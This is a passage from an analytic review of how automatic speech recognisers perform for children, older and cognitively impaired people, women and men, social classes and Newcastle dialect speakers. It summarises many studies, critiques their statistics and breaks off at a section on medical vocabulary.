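For *Arabic Little STT*, Alkadri, Desouki and Al Jallad (2025) recorded 288 children aged 6 to 13 speaking Syrian Arabic into smartphones in classrooms. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 66%, and the smallest Whisper model reached 415% because it added several words for every one spoken.

Alkadri and colleagues compare the 66% with 16.0% for adults and conclude that the error rate is about four times as high for children. But the 16.0% comes from an earlier version of Whisper, which had an error rate of 82% on the children, and the adults were reading prepared sentences. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, with tests of Whisper large-v3 on unscripted speech from YouTube. The model's error rate was 19.1% for videos from Syria, which suggests that the children really were much harder to recognise. But it was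 69.8% for videos from Egypt and 91.9% for Morocco, so dialect alone can produce error rates as high as the children's. Classroom noise probably also raised the children's error rate.

### What causes children's errors?

Age, vocabulary, background noise and the length of a recording often vary together. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, tried to separate their effects with a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which. They considered three kinds of factor:

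- physiological: age and gender
- cognitive: how well the child pronounces the words, as scored by a speech model
- extrinsic: background noise, the number of words in the recording and how rare those words are

They drew the graph from existing knowledge of child development. In it, age and rare vocabulary affect pronunciation, and all the factors affect errors.

They then estimated the average causal effect of each factor, which is the change in the outcome if one could set that factor and leave the others alone. For a cause X and an outcome Y that are each either present (1) or absent (0), it is:

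ACE = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

The "do" means that X is set from outside and not merely observed. Singh and colleagues applied the method to scripted recordings of 993 children, from kindergarten (age 5–6) to grade 10 (age 15–16), and four recognisers. Besides wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, these were HuBERT, a close relative of wav2vec 2.0, and MMS, a multilingual model from Meta. The effects on substituted words were as follows, with a minus sign where errors fall as the factor increases:

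| Factor | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −9.20 | −7.96 | −5.10 | −12.54 |
| Age | −4.36 | −4.10 | −3.25 | −3.60 |
| Pronunciation score | −1.07 | −1.51 | −1.25 | −1.51 |
| Speech louder than noise | −1.08 | −0.99 | −1.21 | −2.19 |
| Gender | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The number of words had the largest effect in every model, followed by age. A short recording gives a recogniser little context for guessing an unclear word. Gender made little difference.

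The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. Singh and colleagues do not give a unit for these effects, so it is unclear whether a step up in age is comparable to a step up in loudness. The pronunciation score comes from a speech model, and some low scores may be partly due to the model having had little training on children's voices. Reading skill and other factors also change between the ages of 5 and 16, so the effect of age cannot all be due to vocal tract size.

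The number of words in each recording also complicates comparisons between ages. Whisper's error rate fell from 84.6% in kindergarten to 37.5% in grade 1 and 17.5% in grade 4. In kindergarten, more than half of the errors were words that Whisper had added. The rate then rose from 18.7% in grade 5 to 30.3% in grade 6, because the older pupils read mostly single words. The causal graph has no arrow from age to the number of words, although age largely determined the number of words in these recordings. Unless the calculation corrects for this, it will understate how much recognition improves with age.

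Singh and colleagues also conclude that further training on children's speech made the models less sensitive to age, but their figures conflict on whether this training reduced errors. In the overall results, wav2vec 2.0's error rate on this collection fell from 54.0% to 32.4%, but in the breakdown by grade it rose in every grade.

Error rates in the Dutch recordings also depended heavily on the task and the setting. Lathouwers and colleagues found that an unmodified Whisper had an error rate of 16.9% on quiet recordings, mostly of whole sentences, and 77.6% on noisy recordings, mostly of single words, from third-graders who were still learning to read. After about eight hours of further training on child speech, the lowest error rates were 5.5% and 70.4% respectively. The 5.5% may be too optimistic, because some of the same children could appear in both the training and the test recordings.

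### How voices age

With age, the vocal folds may no longer close completely, so air leaks between them and the voice sounds breathy or hoarse. Weaker breathing makes it quieter. According to *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR* (2026), changes in the larynx and the lungs also make the voice less stable. Phoneticians measure this as jitter, the variation in pitch from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer, the corresponding variation in loudness. Some people develop a tremor, a slower wobble in the voice. Older people also tend to speak more slowly and pause for longer.

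Pauses can cause errors because recognisers sometimes output words when nobody is speaking. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five stretches of artificial noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between parts of a recording. The average error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6% in English conversations, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% in English sentences read aloud. Artificial noise is a harsher test than a natural pause in a quiet room, but an older person at home may well pause while a television is on.

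### Error rates for older people

In WildASR, the error rates for older adults were 0.2% to 2.9% in English and 18.6% to 52.6% in Chinese. The two groups differ in more than language. The English speakers were 50 or over, so many were probably still working, with voices that had changed little. According to *EchoVoices* (2025), the Chinese clips come from a collection of spontaneous speech by people aged 75 to 85. The clips last only about two seconds on average, which gives a recogniser little context.

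The English clips were also unusually easy. They come from a cleaned-up selection of Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. On ordinary English recordings from Common Voice, the seven systems compared in the *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* had error rates of 5.5% to 14.2%, so Whisper's 0.2% on the older speakers probably reflects the choice of clips more than the speakers' age. Some systems may also have been trained on these recordings, since developers often use Common Voice for training. The result shows that being over 50 need not cause errors, but it does not show how well the systems would transcribe an 80-year-old in conversation.

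van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, tested older people both reading and talking. They recorded ten Dutch volunteers aged 65 or over who discussed quality of life and frailty with a chatbot designed for geriatric care. To protect their privacy, the volunteers answered as if they were someone else of their age. For comparison, van Dijk and colleagues took 200 Common Voice clips of Dutch people aged 60 or over. These are some of the word error rates, ignoring punctuation and fillers such as "uh":

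| Model | Chatbot conversation | Reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 6% | 3% |
| Voxtral Mini | 9% | 4% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 10% | 4% |
| Whisper fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers | 14% | 7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on Dutch | 36% | 19% |

The general multilingual models did better than the two fine-tuned ones, including the one trained on older people's speech. With punctuation and fillers counted, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 4% on the older readers, the same as OpenAI reports for Dutch Common Voice speakers of all ages. Age therefore made little difference when people read aloud.

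The ranking needs some caution because the conversations amount to only 11 minutes of speech, and van Dijk and colleagues made the reference transcripts by correcting the output of Whisper large-v3, a method that favours that model. That bias cannot easily explain why Voxtral, a model from another company, also beat the fine-tuned ones. A model with a low average error rate can still make serious errors. When one participant answered *gaat wel* ("it's okay"), Whisper large-v2 wrote a sentence thanking viewers for watching, which is common in the online videos that Whisper learned from.

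For people over 85 the main evidence is Chinese. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WildElder*, collected 33.7 hours of older people's speech from online videos. They fine-tuned a Chinese recogniser on part of it and tested it on speakers it had not heard:

| Age | Test sentences | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 1,477 | 12.9% |
| 75–80 | 383 | 16.2% |
| 80–85 | 380 | 12.8% |
| 85–90 | 130 | 20.1% |
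| 90–95 | 30 | 24.4% |

The error rate does not rise steadily between 70 and 85, but it is clearly higher after 85. But the two oldest groups are small, and the 30 sentences from people over 90 contain only 254 characters, so one or two speakers could account for the result. The annotators also estimated ages partly from how people looked and sounded. If they placed people with frail voices in an older group, the link between age and errors would look stronger than it is.

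### Separating age from illness

Dementia is a confounder in studies of age because it becomes more common with age and also affects speech. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) compared 83 older Americans who read the same commands to Amazon's Alexa. Two smaller versions of Whisper then transcribed the recordings.

| Group | Speakers | Average age | Word error rate |
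|---|---|---|---|
| No cognitive impairment | 30 | 70.9 | about 12% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 28 | 72.2 | about 14% |
| Dementia | 25 | 77.8 | about 32% |

Cohn and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression to account for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants. Dementia still made a large difference (p < 0.001), while mild impairment did not (p = 0.87).

Age itself had no significant effect (p = 0.43). The estimate was an increase of 1.4 percentage points per decade, with a 95% margin of error of about ±3.3 points. The study therefore rules out age as the main reason for the dementia group's errors, but a modest effect of age remains possible. The study included no young adults, so it cannot show whether healthy older people are harder to recognise than the young.

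People with dementia spoke more quietly and with more shimmer, and both were associated with more errors. Unexpectedly, spending less time in pauses was also associated with more errors. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people with dementia may have paused less after the word "Alexa", where the other speakers stopped briefly. The error gap between the groups was widest for device commands, such as turning on a light, and close to zero for reminders. It was also smaller with the larger of the two Whisper models.

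The difference is probably greater in everyday use, because everyone read from a script and the analysis left out people with severe impairment, some of whom could not finish the task. In free conversation, people with dementia also have to find their own words, so even mild impairment might start to affect recognition. WildElder has no information on health, so undiagnosed dementia could account for part of the rise in errors it shows after age 85.

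## Do recognisers favour men or women?

Recognisers do not consistently favour men or women. Some studies find more errors for women, some find more for men and some find no difference. Which group has more errors can change with the language, the recogniser and the recordings, and no single explanation fits all the results.

### Studies up to 2024

In 2005 Martine Adda-Decker and Lori Lamel reported that recognisers made fewer errors on women's speech than on men's in English and French, in both broadcast news and telephone calls. *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017), the best-known later study, found the opposite. It checked the captions of 80 people, eight men and eight women from each of five English-speaking regions, reading a list of words for an online "accent challenge". The captions had significantly more errors for women, and the gap was widest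 among speakers from New Zealand and New England. According to the Eticas Foundation, an earlier count from 50 videos found that YouTube had captioned 47% of women's words correctly and 60% of men's.

The task was unusually hard because the list consisted of single words that people pronounce differently. *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) tested YouTube again alongside Microsoft's recogniser and found no reliable gender gap in either.

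For *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (2019), Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier trained a recogniser on 100 hours of French radio and television in which women had 23% of the speaking time. On other programmes, its average error rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men. The gap came from spontaneous speech and from people who appeared only briefly. Among presenters and other frequent speakers, the median error rate was 21% for both women and men.

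In Dutch, recognition was worse for men. Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, tested two recognisers on children, teenagers and older adults. An encoder-decoder model made significantly more errors with male teenagers and older men than with women and girls of the same age. The largest gap was 6.5 percentage points, for older adults talking to a machine. The other recogniser, an older type of system, had fewer significant gaps, and in one of them it made more errors with girls. In Mandarin, the gender difference was 0.4 points and not significant.

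In later tests on Dutch, Whisper also mostly recognised women better than men. These tests include Fuckner, Horsman and colleagues (2023), *Uncovering Bias in ASR Systems*, and Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy (2024), *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard*. *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard* also lists other studies that found women were recognised better, including a 2022 test on Casual Conversations, a collection of videos from Meta.

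The broadest comparison, *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024), tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on three collections of recordings covering 19 languages. It found that the favoured gender varied with the language and the model. On average, both models did better with women in two of the three collections. The statistical significance reported for most of the gaps means little, because the team resampled the recordings 1,000 times and ran a t-test on the resulting averages, which can make even a tiny gap significant.

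### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) found that Whisper-small had an error rate of 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men on the "other" half of the LibriSpeech audiobook test. On the same 33 readers, the recogniser that Liu, Veliche and Peng trained had an error rate 34% higher for men than for women. Changing the recogniser therefore reversed the gap, although with so few readers either result could be due to chance.

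Kulkarni, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Biases while Embracing Sustainability*, compared Meta's MMS and four versions of Whisper. None had a significant gender gap on sentences read aloud, but the test had only 257 recordings of women, so it could have missed a modest gap. On a second collection, which they describe as spontaneous speech, all five models did significantly worse with men. They also say that everyone in it said the same words, which suggests these speakers were following a script too.

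Other recent results are just as mixed:

- **Indian languages.** *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a test on the speech of doctors and patients, found slightly more errors for men overall. In Hindi, every Whisper-based model did worse with women, by 2 to 10 points.
- **African American English.** Mojarad and Tang found higher error rates for men in every analysis and with every recogniser, but the difference was significant in only some of them.
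- **Individual speech sounds.** *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested models that transcribe sounds instead of words. Three collections, one of them of African American speech, showed no consistent gender gap. In a fourth, one model's error rate was 6.7 points higher for women.

Gender is rarely the largest source of error. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine company systems and three of their own. For most of these systems, gender, age and region mattered less than how well a person spoke Dutch or whether they had a severe speech impairment, though only one speaker, a man, had such an impairment.

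### Reading and conversation

Researchers have often suggested that recognisers do worse with men than with women in conversation, and that the gap shrinks or reverses when people read aloud. Four studies let us compare how the same recogniser handles careful and casual speech. One is an earlier Dutch test, *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Feng, Kudina and colleagues, 2021). The French figures are medians.

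| Study | Kind of speech | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garnerin and colleagues | French broadcasts, prepared | 18% | 21% |
| | French broadcasts, spontaneous | 61% | 37% |
| Feng and colleagues | Dutch broadcast news | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| | Dutch telephone conversations | 17.9% | 23.2% |
| Fuckner and colleagues (Whisper large-v2) | Native Dutch speakers, reading | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| | Native Dutch speakers, talking to a machine | 16.9% | 16.2% |
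| Raes and colleagues (Whisper-medium) | Dutch news and political programmes | 15.7% | 19.9% |
| | Dutch comedy, children's and chat shows | 36.0% | 31.2% |

Only the 2021 Dutch test fits the suggestion, and its broadcast news came from one woman and three men. In the other three tests, recognisers did worse on women, relative to men, when the speech was casual. The differences with Whisper-medium were not statistically significant, but the French difference was significant and large.

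Background noise could explain why recognisers favour women in some collections of everyday recordings. *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders* (2025) reports fewer errors for women than for men when the noise was at least as loud as the speech. When the speech was 5 decibels louder than the noise, the error rates for men and women did not differ significantly.

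### The share of women in the training data

Recognisers trained mostly on men's speech should do worse with women. Two experiments tested this by varying the share of women in LibriSpeech training recordings. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, trained recognisers from scratch, while ElGhazaly and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-small. They used different halves of the LibriSpeech test, so their trends are comparable but their error rates are not. Each experiment kept the number of training recordings constant, except that the recognisers trained from scratch on only one gender had 30% fewer.

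| Share of women | From scratch: women | From scratch: men | Fine-tuned: women | Fine-tuned: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

When a recogniser was trained from scratch without any women's speech, its error rate rose sharply for women but only slightly for men, so the smaller amount of training data is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise among women. Leaving women out when fine-tuning Whisper made almost no difference, probably because its pretraining had already included many women. Varying women's share of the data between 30% and 70% had little effect in either experiment.

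ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that a share of 60–70% women gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but their own figures make this doubtful. When the share rose from 70% to 80%, the overall error rate rose from 7.6% to 9.9%, and women's error rate rose by 2.1 points. The choice of individual readers is a more likely cause than the share of women. Garnerin and colleagues trained two recognisers on different random selections, each half women and half men, and got overall error rates of 7.7% and 9.3%.

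An unequal share of the training data fits the results for French broadcasts, where men did most of the talking. The recogniser also adapted to each speaker as it went along, which may explain why women who spoke often had no disadvantage. Tatman suspected the same cause for YouTube, but Google's training data was not public. The explanation fails for Dutch, where Feng and colleagues trained on 230 hours of men's speech and 193 hours of women's and still got more errors for men. In Mandarin, women had the larger share of the training data, but there was no significant gap between the results for men and women.

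### Pitch and the vocal tract

Women's voices are higher than men's, though not as high as children's. A typical woman's vocal folds vibrate about 200 times a second, and her vocal tract is about 15 cm long, which makes its resonances roughly 17% higher than a man's. Recognisers do not do worse on women's speech in every case, which suggests that higher voices are not harder to recognise in themselves.

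Tatman tested pitch directly by shifting one woman's recording up and down by as much as 60 Hz. YouTube made only 9 errors in 434 words across the seven versions. Pitch had no significant effect, but with so few errors the test could hardly have detected one.

Attanasio and colleagues, who have stronger evidence, found that pitch, loudness and speaking rate usually differed between men and women but rarely predicted the gap in errors. Together, the three features explained on average only 3% of the variation in error rates between sentences. The clearest exception was SeamlessM4T on speeches from the European Parliament, where higher pitch went with results more favourable to women (a correlation of −0.83). This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

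ElGhazaly and colleagues suggest that recognisers need a wide range of pitches in training. The results for models trained from scratch on men alone fit this suggestion, but the team's own results do not, since fine-tuning on men alone gave a slightly lower overall error rate (8.5%) than fine-tuning on equal shares of men and women (8.7%).

### Telephone codecs

Traditional telephone lines cut off sound above 4,000 Hz. This removes the fourth resonance of a woman's voice, at about 4,080 Hz, and that of a young child's, but not that of a man's. Much of the energy in an "s" is also above the limit, particularly in women's speech. Women's speech should therefore be harder to recognise than men's over the telephone.

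In the available results, recognisers do better with women on the telephone. Women's error rate was 5.3 points lower than men's in the Dutch telephone conversations, and Adda-Decker and Lamel also found an advantage for women in telephone speech. These results do not rule out some damage from codecs, because the men and women said different things and the Dutch recogniser was trained partly on telephone calls. A codec could do more harm to a recogniser trained only on full-quality sound. Transcribing the same recordings before and after compression would show how many errors the codec adds for each speaker.

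### Local and standard forms

Sociolinguists have repeatedly found that men on average use more local forms than women of the same class. In Norwich, for example, Peter Trudgill found that men said "walkin'" for "walking" more often than women did. A recogniser trained mostly on the standard variety should therefore make more errors with men. Adda-Decker and Lamel proposed this explanation in 2005, and other researchers have added that men hesitate more and speak more informally in conversation.

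It fits the results for Dutch telephone calls and African American English, and probably those for Newcastle, where a commercial recogniser also did worse with men. If part of men's disadvantage comes from grammar and word choice, it could explain why models that transcribe individual sounds showed no consistent gender gap among African American speakers.

But the explanation is incomplete even where it fits. Mojarad and Tang included gender in the same regressions as the dialect features they studied, so dropped consonants and missing verbs are unlikely to account for all of the men's extra errors. Feng and colleagues looked for sounds that were particularly hard to recognise in Dutch men's speech and found almost none, since four of the five sounds with the most errors were the same for both genders. The explanation also doesn't account for the French results, where recognisers did much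 worse on women's spontaneous speech, or for the gap in Dutch reading, where speakers could not choose their own words or grammar.

### Speakers outside the two categories

Most of these studies leave out people who are neither men nor women, usually because the collections do not identify them. Attanasio and colleagues did include them, comparing Common Voice volunteers who gave their gender as "Other" with men in five languages. Whisper's error rate for the "Other" group was 37% higher in German, the same in English and 2% lower in Spanish. With SeamlessM4T it was 53% higher in Catalan, 39% higher in English and about the same in French. The group had only 8 recordings in Catalan, and even Spanish, which had the most, had only 86, so the figures show that a large disadvantage is possible but not how common it is.

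The "other" category can also include people with high, low or intermediate pitch, so it does not describe one type of voice. Some people whose voices differ from what listeners expect of their gender choose "male" or "female" instead. A transgender woman with a low-pitched voice may appear in the data as a woman, and any errors in recognising her speech then count towards the women's average. Raes and colleagues had to infer gender in the Dutch broadcasts from clues such as names, which may not match how a person identifies or sounds.

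A gender label combines anatomy, learned habits and social role, so a gap between "men" and "women" cannot show which of these caused the errors. It also covers very different voices. *Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models* (Zee, Zee and Søgaard, 2024) reports frequent significant gender gaps among adolescents, when some boys' voices have broken and others' have not. Researchers could test these causes separately, and include people of any gender, by measuring each speaker's pitch, resonances and use of local forms.

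## Do class and profession change how well a speaker is recognised?

Several tests have found that recognisers make more errors with speakers of lower social class, but none has cleanly separated the effect of class from those of race, age or recording quality. Few researchers have compared occupations directly. The best evidence concerns particular pronunciations, words and phrases that recognisers often get wrong.

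Researchers usually measure class by income, education or occupation, or combine these into a single measure of socioeconomic status. The measures can rank people differently, since a plumber may earn more than a teacher but have less formal education.

### The Newcastle study

Serditova and Tang have done the most detailed work on class within one city. They used a collection of 72 hours of unscripted speech by 160 people from Tyneside, the area around Newcastle. Its human transcribers wrote down local forms as people said them.

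*Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English* (Serditova, Tang and Steffens, 2025) reports a preliminary test of four recognisers on a tenth of the collection. Google's and Deepgram's had word error rates (WER) of 40% to 60%. Rev AI, a commercial service with a setting for British English, did best, but its WER on the whole collection was still 31.95%.

For the 2026 study, Serditova and Tang ran 48 recordings of 83 speakers through Rev AI. Serditova and an assistant, both trained in phonetics, listened to the recordings and sorted the errors by the local feature that seemed to have caused them. They left out errors caused by noise or overlapping speech, and any that they could not confidently link to the dialect. This left 3,005 errors. The examples show what the speaker said and what the recogniser wrote:

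| Type of error | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 1,826 | 60.8% | "like" → "lake"; "bottom" → "bump" |
| Local words and place names | 590 | 19.6% | "nowt" (nothing) → "now" |
| Standardisation | 294 | 9.8% | "wor" → "our"; "tummy" → "stomach" |
| Grammar | 235 | 7.8% | "I says" → "I said"; "me own" → "New Orleans" |
| Missing final s | 39 | 1.3% | "flats" → "flat" |
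| American spelling | 21 | 0.7% | "maths" → "math" |

Three kinds of feature caused 84% of the pronunciation errors. The largest group, with 721 errors, involved vowels that differ in quality from those of southern standard English. Many Newcastle speakers use the same vowel in "foot" and "strut", for example, and the recogniser wrote "soon" for "son". Another 414 errors involved p, t or k pronounced with a catch in the throat, which turned "skipping" into "skiing" and "Saturday" into "Sunday". The third group, with 403 errors, involved vowels that glide in the standard variety but stay steady in Newcastle, so that "fail" became "feel" and "tone" became "tune".

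Some confusions went both ways. The recogniser wrote "see" for "say" 36 times and "say" for "see" 17 times. An automatic correction that replaced one word with the other would therefore create new errors.

Among local words, "aye" (yes) caused the most errors, nearly 200, or 38.3% of vocabulary errors excluding place names. Even "Sunderland", a city about 20 km away, caused about 16 errors. Most grammar errors involved local verb forms and pronouns. The recogniser turned "gan" ("go") into "gun", "me father" into "before" and "meself" into "Michelle".

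These percentages cover only errors that the researchers had already linked to the dialect, so they do not show that pronunciation caused 60.8% of all the recogniser's mistakes. The errors also do not correspond one-to-one with wrong words, because Serditova and Tang were interested in causes. When the recogniser transcribed "wor lass gans" as "we were asking", they counted the pronoun, the noun and the verb as separate errors. Some of the standardisations are not specific to Newcastle. About one in six involved a conjunction, as when the recogniser expanded "cause" to "because", a word people shorten all over the English-speaking world.

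### Measuring two vowels

Deciding by ear whether an accent caused an error is partly subjective, so Serditova and Tang also measured the vowels of "face" and "goat". They chose 12 speakers with few, average or many errors on these vowels and analysed 1,030 examples of the "face" vowel and 827 of the "goat" vowel.

For each example, they tracked how the resonances of the vocal tract moved during the vowel. They summarised each track as a sum of cosine curves and kept only the first few. With t running from 0 at the start of the vowel to 1 at the end, a resonance f is roughly:

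f(t) ≈ c₀ + c₁ cos(πt) + c₂ cos(2πt) + …

Here c₀ gives the average frequency, c₁ the overall rise or fall, and c₂ the bend in the middle. Every term after c₀ is zero in a perfectly steady vowel, while c₁ is large in a vowel that glides.

An older woman with only one error had long glides in both vowels, close to the standard pronunciation. Two speakers of equal age, a man with 15 errors and a woman with 12, had short glides or glides towards a neutral "uh". This supports the claim that the local vowels caused the errors.

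However, Serditova and Tang support the link with examples and report no statistical test of it. The number of errors also depends on how often a person used these vowels. A stronger test would compare the vowels the recogniser got right with those it got wrong in the same person's speech.

The number of errors also varied between people of similar background. Of two women of the same age and class, one had one error and the other had five. A man and a woman, also matched by age and class, had six and fourteen errors.

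### Class in the Newcastle figures

Serditova and Tang then divided the 3,005 errors by social group:

| Variable | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Class | Students 28.4%, working class 25.5%, middle class 19.3%, retired 18.4% |
| Age | 16–20: 26.3%, 21–40: 18%, 41–60: 24.4%, 61–90: 31.4% |
| Gender | Men 57.4%, women 42.6% |

Serditova and Tang infer that recognisers may suit middle-class speech better than that of students or the working class. Their figures cannot establish this, because they are shares of errors, not error rates. Working-class speakers had 1.32 times as many errors as middle-class speakers. If they also spoke 1.32 times as many words, the two groups had the same error rate. Serditova and Tang balanced the sample by gender and age, but by class only "where possible", so the classes may have contributed different amounts of speech.

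The class categories also include "student" and "retired", which describe a stage of life, so a surgeon's daughter and a cleaner's daughter at the same university would both count as students. People over 60 accounted for 31.4% of the errors and retired people for only 18.4%, so some older speakers must be in other categories. The four class shares add up to 91.6%, which leaves about one error in twelve unassigned.

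The types of error are more informative because they do not depend on how much each group spoke. Grammar accounted for 12% of errors for working-class speakers and 7% for middle-class speakers, while local words accounted for 16% and 10.5% respectively. This fits the usual finding that working-class speakers use more local forms. But a larger share of grammar errors could also mean that a group had fewer errors of other kinds.

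A few speakers can distort even these shares. In the preliminary study, two men used "aye" persistently and the recogniser got it wrong every time, so Serditova and colleagues left the word out of their charts. In the larger study, local words made up 24% of men's errors and 13% of women's, and a few men who often say "aye" could account for much of that difference.

Serditova and Tang also fitted a mixed-effects regression to the number of errors of each type per speaker. They tried models with class, age and recording quality, but the best one used only the type of error, gender and the individual speaker:

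log(expected errors) = β₀ + β_type + β_gender + β_type×gender + r_speaker

Neither class nor age predicted the number of errors well enough to stay in the model. The model has no term for the number of words spoken, unlike the regression that Liu, Veliche and Peng proposed. A talkative person therefore appears to be recognised badly, although the speaker term accounts for part of this effect.

The failure to find a class effect is only weak evidence that class makes no difference. The 83 speakers were split into four categories, with an average of about 21 people in each. Using Herron and colleagues' formula and their assumed standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison between groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point gap, but could easily miss a five-point gap. Serditova and Tang note that their groups were unequal, and that class differences in speech may be smaller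 in a mainly working-class city.

Another possible reason is that many of the recogniser's errors came from local pronunciations that people of several classes share. Of the 1,826 pronunciation errors that Serditova and colleagues list, steady vowels caused 403, and they report that young middle-class women lead the use of the steady vowel in "face". Dropping the h at the start of a word, which is a working-class habit in Newcastle, caused only 19.

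The study provides good evidence that specific features of Newcastle English lead to specific errors. Serditova and colleagues went further in 2025 and concluded that dialect features matter more than social factors. But social factors can affect recognition through dialect features. If working-class people get more errors because they use more local forms, a regression that includes those forms will show little or no effect of class, even though working-class users get worse transcripts.

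### Other evidence on class

A much larger gap appears in Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve (2021), in *ASR4REAL*, a test of ten recognisers that included interviews with African Americans. These are the median error rates for speakers whom the collection describes as upper or lower working class:

| Recogniser | Upper working class | Lower working class |
|---|---|---|
| RASR (large version) | 25.2% | 43.9% |
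| Google | 29.1% | 49.7% |
| RASR (small version trained to imitate a larger model) | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | 39.3% | 70.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (large, pretrained on 960 hours) | 37.8% | 96.3% |

All ten recognisers did worse with the lower group. Since everyone in the collection is African American, a difference between Black and White speakers cannot explain the gap. Age, home city or recording quality could still explain it, because Riviere and colleagues did not adjust for them.

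Some segments also appear to have been faulty. For Google and two other systems, the word error rate at the 90th percentile was infinite, which is possible only when a reference transcript contains no words. Google's median for the whole collection was 58.1%, higher than for either class, which means that many speakers belonged to neither group. The direction of the gap between the classes is credible because it appears in every system, but its size is doubtful, and recognisers have improved greatly since 2021.

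In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) used fictional characters to avoid the privacy problems of asking people about their class. They collected 95,000 utterances from 19 television series and films and labelled each production by the class and race of its main characters. *The Wire* represented lower-class Black speakers, for instance, and *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* upper-class ones. In the American productions, three recognisers made fewer errors when the characters were of higher class, and fewer when most of them were white. The trend was strongest for wav2vec 2.0.

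This is weak evidence about real speakers. Actors perform an idea of how a class talks, and with so few productions, differences between classes cannot be separated from differences between shows. For example, a police drama filmed in the street has more background noise than a comedy filmed in a studio. *Trailer Park Boys*, one of the series labelled as American, is Canadian. Cercas Curry and colleagues could not match lines to characters, so they scored each episode as a whole. They also used subtitles as the reference text, and subtitles often shorten what people say.

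Results by income are less consistent. On Fair-speech, all nine recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested did best with affluent speakers, but eight of them did worst with the middle-income group, and Herron and colleagues found no consistent effect of income among otherwise similar people. *Voice of India* (2026), a large test of recognisers on everyday Indian speech, found slightly more errors for people with higher incomes and suggests that they may mix languages more within a sentence. Educated people in India often switch into English, which may make their speech less like the training data.

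### Occupation

People change register with the occasion, so someone who tests a recogniser only on a hospital ward cannot tell whether nurses are hard to recognise in general or whether the difficulty comes from the way people talk on a ward.

Comparing the same nurse's speech at work and at home would show the effect of register. To find the effect of occupation, researchers would have to compare nurses with people in other jobs in a shared situation, such as chatting with friends. They would also need to match the groups for class, because jobs and class overlap. Even then, people with the same job title can speak differently, as Labov found among shop workers.

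Serditova and Tang describe one study that tested occupation directly, *Unveiling Performance Bias in ASR Systems* by Jahan and colleagues (2025). It covered twenty recognisers and four collections of English. Recognition differed little consistently by gender or age, but it differed notably by occupation, birthplace, location and native language. These differences were clearest between African American and mainstream American English. If Black and White speakers in the collections tended to have different jobs, dialect could explain part of the difference by occupation.

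Another project from the same group, *FaiST* (Jahan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested only race. It compared people who identify themselves as Asian American or African American in podcasts and online interviews with White speakers from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews, and found racial bias in eighteen recognisers. Occupation was not measured but may have affected this comparison, since celebrities often have more practice at speaking in public and may have better microphones. *Towards Fair Speech Recognition* (Jahan, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026), which later tested a method for reducing bias, also judged fairness by race.

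People who speak for a living seem easier to recognise. In the French broadcasts that Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier studied, presenters and other frequent speakers had a median error rate well below the average for all speakers. Comparing a median with an average exaggerates the contrast, because a few very bad results raise an average more than a median. Presenters also use good microphones and often a script, so the advantage may come more from the register than from the person.

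Riviere and colleagues give a rough idea of how much preparation matters. The large RASR model had a median error rate of 6.5% on people reading a set text, 15.7% on speeches in the European Parliament and 27.4% on conversations between Americans. Google's rates were 8.2%, 16.0% and 21.9%. Foreign accents cannot explain why conversation was harder, because the politicians were speaking English as a foreign language and the Americans were mostly speaking their own. But these were different people recorded in different rooms, and nobody has shown that a politician's error rate would rise by the same amount in private conversation.

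### Vocabulary: medicine

Doctors use words that are rare in everyday speech, some of which differ from each other by a single sound, such as "hypotension" (low blood pressure) and "hypertension" (high blood pressure). When the sound is unclear, a decoder tends to output the more common word, so even a doctor with a standard accent can get a wrong transcript.

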